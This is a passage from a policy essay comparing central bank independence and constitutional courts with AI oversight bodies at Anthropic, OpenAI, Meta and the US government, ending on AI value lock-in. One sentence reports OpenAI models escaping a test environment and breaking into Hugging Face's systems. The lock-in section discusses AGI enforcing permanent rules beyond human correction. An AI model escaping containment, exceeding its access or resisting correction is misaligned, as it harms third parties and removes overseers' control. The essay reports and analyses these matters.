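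A rise from 0.25 to 0.75 would be a complete transformation, so the results for ordinary reforms are more useful. In a 2025 presentation, Athanasopoulos and colleagues used a second method that directly estimates the price level in each year after a reform. A typical increase of 0.05 left prices about 14 percent lower after ten years than they would otherwise have been, or roughly 1.5 percent a year. That is about twice the effect that the first equation implies for the same increase. The second method, as described in the working paper, has no constant for each year, so the estimated effect of independence may include some of the fall in inflation that occurred across most of the world in the 1980s and 1990s.

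The size of the effect also seems much less certain than its direction. In rich countries, large reforms lowered prices by less than 4 percent over ten years, while reforms of all sizes lowered them by about 7 percent. If the effect grew with the degree of independence, large reforms should have lowered prices more.

In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a study published by the European Central Bank, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) investigated how independence works, using data from 155 countries over the same period. They measured excess money growth (money supply growth minus real output growth) rather than inflation. They also measured credibility, or how well a bank keeps people's inflation expectations close to its target. Greater independence lowered excess money growth and raised credibility, and larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect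 on money growth.

The effects were strongest in democracies, but Athanasopoulos and colleagues found larger gains in developing countries. A theory that Jung and colleagues discuss can explain both findings. Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors argued in 2008 that reform does little where rulers face so few constraints that they can ignore the law, or so many that policy was already sound, and that countries in between therefore have the most to gain.

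These studies are not independent checks on one another, since Romelli built the index and co-wrote both. The political scientist Ana Carolina Garriga coded the laws of 192 countries herself, using a different index. Her *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (2025) also found lower inflation where legal independence was higher, which gives some reassurance. But she ran the comparison only to check her coding and did not claim to show cause and effect.

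### Do countries that dislike inflation choose independence?

The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that central bank independence does not itself produce low inflation. In some countries, groups that lose from inflation, above all banks and other financial firms, are strong enough to make politicians fight it. The same groups want an independent central bank. If Posen is right, copying an independence law into a country without such groups will achieve little, and a country that has them could keep inflation low without the law.

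This objection is serious for Alesina and Summers, who compared different countries, but weaker against studies that follow each country through time. If Germans have always disliked inflation more than Italians, including a constant for each country removes that difference. But public opinion also changes. As Jung and colleagues note, governments have often made their central banks more independent in response to high inflation. Voters who are tired of rising prices may elect a government that reforms the central bank and cuts its own borrowing in the same year, and the estimated effect of the reform would then include the effect of lower borrowing.

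Unusually high inflation also tends to fall back regardless of policy, so the equation includes four years of past inflation. To deal with changes in opinion, Athanasopoulos and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of independence that did not come from a country's current politics. They predicted each country's independence score from its earlier score, its neighbours' scores, and whether it had recently been in a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which often asks for central bank reform in return for loans. They found similar effects on inflation when they used the predicted scores in place of the real ones.

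This helps only if the three predictors affect inflation through central bank independence alone, which is doubtful. The IMF usually asks borrowers to cut their deficits too. Neighbouring countries may also turn against inflation together, as many in Latin America did in the 1990s. So Posen's argument still explains some of the association, but is unlikely to explain all of it. A better test would hold the country and its laws fixed and change only how hard politicians push the central bank.

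### When the law stays the same and politicians push harder

Legal independence scores can differ greatly from practice. By Garriga's measure, Japan, India and Australia did not have legally independent central banks at the end of 2023, yet Japan spent most of the previous 25 years struggling to raise inflation. Garriga also found that 42 of the 174 reforms since 2000 reduced independence, including some in Venezuela and Belarus. Earlier datasets tended to leave out authoritarian countries with weaker central banks, so they made the world's central banks look more independent than they were.

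Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) looked at practice more directly in an IMF working paper, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*. They collected all 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024 and read news reports about each one to judge whether politics had driven the old governor's departure or the new one's appointment. They counted 50 political changes, 45 of them in emerging markets. A country's score on Romelli's index was unrelated to how often it had such changes.

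The three economists compared countries in the months after a political change of governor with countries where no governor had changed around that time. After the political changes, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Forecasters also expected the new governors to respond less strongly to inflation. For each extra percentage point of inflation they expected, forecasters expected a governor appointed in the ordinary way to set interest rates about 0.73 points higher, and a politically appointed one to set them only about 0.5 points higher.

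The effect of a political appointment on long-term inflation expectations depended largely on the governor's views. When the new governor had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government, expectations rose by between half a point and one point within two years. When the new governor was orthodox, they hardly moved. However, Bolhuis and colleagues classified governors partly from news coverage of their whole time in office. A governor who let inflation rise was probably more likely to be labelled "unorthodox", so the estimated difference between the two groups may be too large.

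The best evidence for the United States comes from presidents' diaries. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the daily schedules of presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. A president may call the Fed's chair for advice during a recession, so the number of contacts does not by itself measure pressure.

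Drechsel used a set of meetings whose purpose historians largely agree on. In the second half of 1971, Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 34 times. Drechsel built a statistical model of six quarterly series from 1933 to 2016, including contacts between presidents and the Fed, interest rates, prices and output. He defined political pressure as a disturbance that raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and he required it to explain most of the contacts in late 1971. He could then use the model to look for similar disturbances in other years.

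In the model, ten extra presidential contacts with the Fed in a quarter eventually raise the price level by about 4 percent. Half of Nixon's effort over six months would be 17 contacts, which at the same rate would raise prices by about 7 percent over a decade. A president who pressed the Fed to help the economy got higher prices but no more output. Pressure also contributed to inflation under Lyndon Johnson, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, but hardly at all under Clinton.

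Drechsel assumed that pressure raises prices in the first two quarters, so his finding is only that they keep rising for years afterwards. The estimate is also imprecise, and the 7 percent assumes that all 17 contacts were about pressure. But he checked whether other events of 1971, such as the end of the dollar's link to gold, could explain the pattern, and found that a general inflationary disturbance that year raised prices only briefly. The results were similar when he added Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second known case.

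The two studies disagree about growth. In the IMF economists' study, growth rose for a time after political appointments. The time-inconsistency model allows for a brief gain from surprise inflation, but inflation caused by American presidents' pressure on the Fed may not have been a surprise. Drechsel found that newspapers widely discussed this pressure, and that it raised inflation expectations much more than an ordinary interest rate cut did.

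His study is also the most useful reply to Posen. It mainly compares the United States with itself over time, and the Fed's legal position changed little between the height of Nixon's pressure and Clinton's near-silence. Americans' dislike of inflation did change over those decades, so the study does not fully answer Posen. Still, prices rose after political pressure in a country that already had an independent central bank and a powerful financial industry.

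### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Rich countries with independent central banks then had their worst inflation in about 40 years. Annual inflation peaked in 2022 at 9.1 percent in the United States, 10.6 percent in the euro area and 11.1 percent in Britain. The Fed did not start raising interest rates until March 2022, when inflation was already around 8 percent.

Defenders of independence can say that it was never supposed to prevent the inflation that followed the pandemic. The pandemic disrupted supply, Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, and central bankers misjudged how long inflation would last. Independence protects against politicians who want too much inflation, but it doesn't prevent bad forecasts. How central banks responded to the inflation is a fairer test. The Fed raised its rate from near zero to above 5 percent in about 16 months, and the European Central Bank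 also raised rates quickly, although some politicians objected. Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin, shared a complaint that central banks were protecting their credibility by driving economies into recession.

Turkey shows what can happen without that protection. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years and pressed for lower interest rates as prices rose. Official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. This fits the IMF paper's findings on political appointments, though one extreme case proves little about the Fed.

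The defence is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any failure. If low inflation counts as a success for independence and high inflation counts as bad luck, no record could count against independence. In October 2026, the Fed had still not fully met its own 2 percent goal. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) argue in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that accountability should include a way to sanction a central bank that misses the objectives in its mandate, and that people too often treat transparency as enough. At least everyone could see the failure, because statistical offices published inflation figures every month and nobody had to ask the central banks whether they had met their goals.

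### What would count as success for a court?

Constitutional judges have no equivalent of the 2 percent target. Dyevre's draft paper *The Empirical Case for Judicial Review* describes two standards that people use to judge their success, often without saying which. Under one, judges are agents of the people who wrote the constitution, and they succeed if laws comply with it, whether or not anyone is better off. Under the other, judges are trustees who succeed if they improve the country's laws and policies.

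Where the constitutional text is vague, the judges' own rulings settle what compliance means, so a court judged by its compliance would be assessing its own work. Applying the trustee standard requires evidence that policy is better than it would have been without the court. Dyevre thinks this standard fits real courts more closely, because the rules that protect judges do little to keep them to the framers' choices. He also thinks it is hard to apply, since people with different politics share no criteria for judging what courts produce.

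*The Bounds of Law* (2026), which opens a symposium in the Harvard Law Review, starts from Richard Fallon and Daniel Meltzer's more modest standard, that remedies should be good enough to "keep government generally within the bounds of law". The word "generally" allows for some victims of illegal conduct to go without a remedy. This seems about right as an aim, and applying it doesn't require judging whether each policy was wise. But it doesn't specify how much illegality a court can miss before it has failed.

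### Do independent courts protect rights?

One way around the problem is to count how often governments violate their own constitutions. Chilton and Versteeg (2018), in *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, tested whether governments respect constitutional rights more where independent courts can strike down laws. They found no evidence that governments do.

They also report that countries with independent courts generally respect rights more. Both findings can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments respect free speech in 80 percent of countries with independent courts and 40 percent of countries without them, whether or not the constitution mentions free speech. Independent courts would appear to protect speech, but writing the right into the constitution would have made no difference in either group. Wealth, history and politics might produce both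 independent courts and respect for rights.

Chilton and Versteeg suggest four reasons why courts may achieve so little. Politicians punish courts that get in their way too often. Russia's constitutional court, for example, lost a series of confrontations with President Boris Yeltsin, and the government shut it down two years after its creation. Judges know this can happen, so they use technical grounds to avoid dangerous cases. When they do rule, they mostly stay close to what the majority wants. Finally, courts cannot stop some violations, because torture happens in secret and a right to housing requires money that judges do not control.

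Rights that organised groups use did better in the data. Trade unions defend the right to unionise, political parties defend the right to form parties, and churches defend religious freedom. In Russia, religious groups went to court, lobbied lawmakers and circulated petitions. Future victims of police mistreatment have no comparable group to defend them.

This bears on an older dispute about whether courts are most useful where political support for a right is weak. Landau's *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review* contrasts scholars who think political protection makes judicial review unnecessary with others, mostly social scientists, who think judges need outside support to achieve much. Chilton and Versteeg's results support the second view. They also weaken the argument that courts protect unpopular minorities, who usually have the fewest organised allies.

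Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones reported more encouraging results in 2014. They tested how well many factors predicted government repression, and features of a country's legal system, including judicial independence, predicted it better than most. This does not show that courts reduced repression. Chilton and Versteeg's finding also does not rule out an effect, because legislators may drop bills they expect judges to strike down, and datasets of rights violations do not record laws that were never passed.

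Even the most famous rulings are hard to assess. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Ten years later, only about 1 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The legal scholar Pamela Karlan, writing in Boston Review, accepts that the ruling by itself integrated few schools. But she argues that it gave critical support to the movement that won the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which provided much better tools for ending segregation. If she is right, the ruling mattered a great deal, but nobody can say how much of the later change would have happened without the ruling.

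### Public support for courts

Judges command no police and collect no taxes, so they depend on other people's willingness to obey. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, who have studied where that willingness comes from, distinguish approval of a court's recent rulings from diffuse support, a commitment to the institution that can survive rulings people dislike. They measure diffuse support with survey questions such as whether it would be better to do away with a court that kept making unpopular decisions.

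In 1998 Gibson, Caldeira and Vanessa Baird compared attitudes to the highest courts of 18 countries. They found that people tend to credit a court for decisions they like more than they blame it for decisions they dislike. This helps courts survive, since a court that lasts long enough will have pleased many different groups. But it also makes public support a poor measure of a court's performance, because mistakes do little to lower that support.

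Support can still collapse when one side keeps losing. In July 2025, Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans approved of the Supreme Court's performance, the lowest figure it had recorded. About 75 percent of Republicans approved, compared with about 11 percent of Democrats. In Germany, by contrast, surveys have regularly ranked the Federal Constitutional Court among the country's most trusted institutions, perhaps partly because its judges must be elected by two-thirds majorities.

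Republicans and Democrats were looking at the same rulings, so the gap in their trust mostly reflects whether they liked the outcomes. These figures therefore don't show which court decides better. Trust is still valuable because politicians run a greater risk when they attack a court the public wants to keep.

### When results can justify power

Results can justify an unelected body's power only if people can use them to tell a good body from a bad one. That requires frequent results that outsiders can observe and trace to the body, and an agreed goal to compare them with.

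Frequent results are needed partly because a single success, even a spectacular one, is weak evidence that a committee is good. Suppose a good committee makes the right decision 80 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent of the time, and that a country's committee is equally likely to be either kind. After one right decision, the chance that the committee is good rises from 50 percent to only 62 percent. After 16 right decisions out of 20, it is about 98 percent.

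| Condition | Central banks setting interest rates | Constitutional courts deciding on rights |
|---|---|---|
| Results come often | The Fed's committee holds eight regular meetings a year | Rulings are frequent, but a major question may return only after decades |
| Outsiders can observe them | Statistical offices publish inflation every month | Violations are often hidden, and laws that legislators never pass leave no trace |
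| They are traceable to the body | Partly, by comparing many countries and reforms | Rarely, because movements, parties and later laws also matter |
| There is an agreed goal | Usually low inflation, often with a number | A text whose meaning is the subject of the dispute |

The evidence for central bank independence has several limits. Economists can attribute lower inflation to independence only because they could compare hundreds of reforms, including many that reduced independence. The effects took up to ten years to appear in full, which is longer than most governors serve. It is much harder to judge how well a particular committee did in a particular year, as the arguments about 2022 show. The evidence also covers only the agreed goal of controlling inflation. It supports letting central bankers set interest rates for that purpose, but not letting them decide who should gain from asset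 purchases or how banks should treat climate change.

Results come closer to justifying some court rulings than others. If a government postpones an election and judges order it to go ahead, everyone can see whether the vote took place, and most people agree that it should have. But people who disagree about what equality or dignity requires will also disagree about whether a ruling on it was a success. Judges need some other justification for such rulings, such as the authority of the people who adopted the constitution or the public's ability to amend it.

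## How existing AI oversight bodies compare

Nobody has created a body to make permanent commitments about AI, but four existing arrangements use some features of central banks or courts to oversee technology companies. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. A foundation controls OpenAI and can hold back its models. Meta's Oversight Board rules on what the company removes from Facebook and Instagram. The US government gets access to some AI models before companies release them. None of these is a non-majoritarian institution in Thatcher and Stone Sweet's sense, because the first three are private and elected officials manage the fourth.

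### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and with the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that this legal form allowed directors to consider the public but gave them little incentive to do so, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. To address this, it gave five trustees with no financial stake in the company a special share that lets them elect some of the directors.

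Anthropic's leaders designed the trust with outside lawyers and academics, and its board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic has since explained that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one seat was empty in October 2026. One of the four serving trustees was Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.

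The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. In this respect the trust is more like the two chambers of parliament that elect the justices of Germany's constitutional court than like the court itself.

The trust's visible decisions are therefore appointments. In April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. One of them resigned the next month, and the trust had still not filled the seat on 7 October. The vacancy left its appointees with three of the six occupied seats, one short of a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted that day on the forum LessWrong, notes that the chief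 executive breaks ties.

Anthropic's stockholders have always been able to change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case it did not get the experiment right the first time, and it designed the required majorities to rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check whether it could, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. As of early October 2026, the company still had not published it, or a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint.

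Anthropic's plan to list its shares on the stock market also gives power to its founders. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders receives one share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, so four people can settle most such votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share lapses after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

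Anthropic's S-1 filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Their control could help the company keep costly safety promises that impatient investors might press it to abandon. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, executives supervised by the trust's directors can help remove the trust's power over them, whereas central bankers have no vote on who appoints them.

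Stockholders who think directors have neglected the public purpose would also struggle to win in court. Delaware law protects directors of a public benefit corporation if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which stockholders challenged a deal that gave two lenders control of a student-loan company. The judge dismissed the complaint because the stockholders had not overcome this protection. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

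### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

Two elected officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, helped write OpenAI's governance arrangements. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after the attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the Foundation's special shares let its board appoint and dismiss the company's directors.

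When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware News (2025) that the agreement "requires primacy for safety and security". This order of priorities is clearer than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance several interests without a ranking.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee with more direct power than Anthropic's trust. When OpenAI (2024) created it, the committee could only make recommendations to the board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who left the committee later that year. The committee can now stop the release of a model, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original restructuring plan.

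The public knows a little about how the committee has used this power because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused further delays, and that the company had not resisted. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened. It also has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell where the committee's authority ends.

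In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, but nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members serve part-time and would need staff who could examine the company's systems without relying on the managers the committee oversees.

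The coalition also criticised the overlap between the two boards. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The agreements required the Foundation to have a second member who was not on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. It has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. It said the appointment would bring in someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and he still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Few people have this kind of expertise, so the same person may be in demand at two rival companies and in government.

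The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, according to LAist, and Not For Private Gain put it close to $200 billion by September 2026. The stake could pay for a great deal of charity, but a delay that lowers OpenAI's value leaves the Foundation with less to give away. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, and federal law bars Fed governors from owning shares in banks.

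OpenAI's employees also overrode its board without any legal power to do so. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board reversed its decision within days. A central bank's staff cannot take the job of setting interest rates to a competitor, but an oversight body inside a company depends on employees and investors who can leave, even if its legal rights are strong.

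### Meta's Oversight Board

Of the four bodies, the Oversight Board is the most like a court. Users, or Meta itself, bring it disputes about particular posts, and it publishes reasoned decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the company should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own. Meta wrote the board's charter in 2019 after consulting outsiders, chose the first co-chairs, and worked with them to choose the other early members.

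Members of Meta's Oversight Board now propose their own successors, who can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees of a separate trust, which Meta funds, formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for an unwelcome ruling. Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board must agree to any change to the charter. On paper, members are therefore protected from dismissal much as judges are.

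Meta's Oversight Board has much less power than a court. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decisions on particular posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the board's recommendations on general rules. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. It also found that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. The company chose a two-year suspension. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech on its own authority. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily but could not annul the new rules.

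*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats the board as the leading example of a company copying a public institution. Abiri accepts that the board's procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can only justify how Meta moderates speech, not why it should have that power at all. The same distinction applies to courts, which take their authority from a constitution as well as from fair hearings.

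### Government access before release

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly did not require licensing, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

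Early access lets officials look for dangers before anyone can misuse a model, and an executive order is faster than legislation in a field that changes every few months. But a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days may not feel free to refuse early access. Congress did not choose the framework's goal, and the officials who run it answer to the president. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

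In Majone's terms, these officials are agents. This gives voters someone to blame, which Roberts valued in *Slaughter*, though voters can hardly judge a test whose terms are secret. It also weakens any promise about future testing, because the next president can change the framework with another order.

### Differences from a central bank and a court

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation and its committee | Oversight Board | US pre-release framework |
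|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote its mandate? | Anthropic, with outside advisers | OpenAI, with concessions to two attorneys general | Meta, after consultation | The president, by executive order |
| Who appoints and removes its members? | Trustees elect successors, in consultation with Anthropic; removal rules are unpublished | The Foundation's board chooses its own members and those of the committee | Members propose successors; trustees appoint them and remove them only for misconduct | The president and officials who answer to the president |
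| Who can override or abolish it? | Large stockholder majorities; by one reading, founders and employees together | Attorneys general and courts can enforce the agreements; staff forced a reversal in 2023 | Meta can reject its advice and stop funding it | The president, or Congress by statute |
| What must it publish? | No public filings of its own | No reasons for its decisions; the company owes an annual report on its mission | Reasoned decisions and annual reports | No known duty |
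| What has it visibly decided? | Appointments to Anthropic's board | Two formal requests to delay models | Rulings on individual posts, including Trump's | No published decisions; the June withdrawal used separate export powers |

The first difference is that Congress wrote the Fed's mandate, whereas Anthropic and Meta wrote the mandates of the bodies that oversee them. OpenAI comes closer to the public model because two elected officials could demand changes. None of the four has a goal like 2 percent inflation, so all would have trouble meeting Tucker's first criterion. Anthropic's trustees, for example, have no published figure that would show them when its directors have struck the wrong balance.

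Members of the private bodies also largely choose their own successors. This protects the bodies from politicians, and a company could reasonably cite Trump's attempts to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook to justify that protection. But later presidents and Senates can gradually change the Fed's Board, while nobody outside the private bodies has a regular chance to replace their members. If the first members share a blind spot, they may well choose successors who share it.

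Meta's board explains its decisions best but has the least power, since it rules mostly on single posts. OpenAI's committee can stop a model's release without publishing its reasons, so the public currently depends on what its chair happens to say under oath. This secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of why a model was dangerous might help people misuse it. As a compromise, the committee could adapt the Fed's practice of releasing transcripts after five years. It could disclose immediately that it had delayed a release and on what general grounds, then publish the details when they no longer posed a risk.

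There is also too little evidence to judge these bodies by their results. A committee that delayed two models may have been careful or may have intervened far too rarely, and judging which would require knowing the risks of every model it approved.

### Who writes the rules for AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than any of these bodies, write the documents that set out how Claude and ChatGPT should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which takes precedence over its more specific guidelines. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, led the writing, with contributions from colleagues and comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users, so that a model can resolve conflicts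 between them.

Anthropic can amend Claude's constitution, and OpenAI can amend its Model Spec, without anyone else's consent. No published rule requires Anthropic's trust to approve changes to the constitution, although the trust could in principle appoint directors who object to them. OpenAI's safety committee might be able to block some changes to the Model Spec, depending on what "safety and security" covers.

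Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later adopted one of the principles, about accessibility for disabled people. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge model responses, compared their judgments with its Model Spec, and changed some passages. In both cases, the company decided which of the participants' views to adopt.

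Anthropic's constitution says the company keeps final oversight of Claude because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training, not because it has any special wisdom. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to revise the documents that guide their models as they learn from mistakes, which is harder if every change needs outside approval. OpenAI publishes dated versions with a record of changes, so outsiders can at least see what it has altered.

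Abiri objects that a company can improve its procedures without gaining a credible link to any political community. Abiri recommends writing the important rules in institutions that the public already recognises, explaining them in terms people can follow, and guaranteeing an impartial review of disputed decisions. Publishing the documents partly meets the second recommendation. Neither company offers an outside review with power over its text.

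The word "constitution" can mislead when applied to Anthropic's document for Claude. No single institution controls Germany's Basic Law, whereas Anthropic writes, interprets, enforces and amends Claude's constitution. The company can therefore correct a bad rule easily, but the text binds it only as long as it wants to be bound. Requiring outside consent for amendments would make the company's commitments more credible but mistakes harder to fix, the same trade-off legislators face when they entrench a law.

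### What *Slaughter* leaves for a new US agency

A public agency could answer some of these criticisms. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the bill, Congress would set the rule, as it did for the Fed.

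Even before *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the head of an ordinary cabinet department. Since the ruling, Congress can no longer prevent such dismissals by giving enforcement to a commission whose members are protected from removal, and the Fed's exception is unlikely to extend to an AI commission.

This is a particular problem for a pause. Suppose Congress passed the bill and a later president wanted faster development, to help the economy before an election or to keep ahead of China. The president could replace a strict secretary with one who read "precursor" narrowly. The ban would remain law, but companies could foresee weak enforcement and prepare for it, much as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build on the flood plain.

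Congress could reduce the problem by defining the banned systems precisely, which would leave a secretary less to interpret. It could also require the department to publish its reasons and let courts review them, though judges are often reluctant to order an agency to enforce a law.

Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. A similar office could evaluate AI models and report publicly on whether the department was doing its job. It could not order a company to stop, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

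State officials are another possibility, since *Slaughter* concerns the president's control of the federal executive. California's attorney general can enforce the agreement with OpenAI without the president's approval, unless Congress passes a law that overrides the state's powers.

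## Whether any body could meet the conditions for permanent commitments

Every commitment described so far depends on people to maintain it. Advanced AI might remove that dependence, and people could not then correct the mistake of giving the wrong body the power to make permanent commitments.

### Why AI might make a commitment last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the main argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They call a feature of society locked in when its long-run future has gone from quite uncertain to much less uncertain. The philosopher William MacAskill goes through their central example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

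Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, then puts it in charge of the army and the police. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The working copies will change as they learn, so the government sometimes reloads the original and has it check them for drift. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

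Rival states could bind themselves in a similar way if each could inspect the other's AI systems. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country could bind itself alone, for example by irrevocably promising to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction even if retaliation would hurt it too.

In the past, rulers who wanted to control the future died, lost wars or failed to foresee a new technology. MacAskill thinks each of these obstacles could disappear. Digital minds would not have to age, a world government would have no rivals, and a civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything would face few surprises. He thinks it reasonably likely, though not certain, that events in our lifetimes will have effects this lasting.

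The argument is weakest at the handover from one generation of AI to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that its AI systems will not help to trample them. A system might agree to help build a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee. But developers can't yet steer even one system reliably, and steering a long series of them would presumably be harder. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of preserving the guarantee, the guarantee would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 handovers. Developers also want to be able to change a system's goals when they find a mistake, and a permanent guarantee would, by design, remove that ability.

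*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as maintenance that nobody can finish in advance. If that is right, an AI system that protects a permanent rule will need maintainers, and anyone with enough access to keep the system working as intended may also be able to change the rule.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He thought the book confused two processes. In one, an immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its values. In the other, competition among many groups might gradually make the "fittest" values the most common, a result nobody chooses. In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge similarly traced human values to evolutionary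 competition and argued that values tend to drift where competitive pressure eases.

If Hanson and Millidge are right, writing values down and leaving AI systems to follow them will not preserve those values. An enforcer would have to suppress both competition and drift, which takes much more power than any court has. Permanence is therefore far from assured. But a rule enforced for 300 years would still bind about ten generations, so the conditions for making such a rule matter even if it does not last forever.

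### Three imagined bodies

Whether such a body meets Tucker's seven criteria depends heavily on what it does. Suppose a legislature bans training any AI system with more than a set amount of computing power, reviews the limit every five years, and creates a *safety inspectorate* to enforce it.

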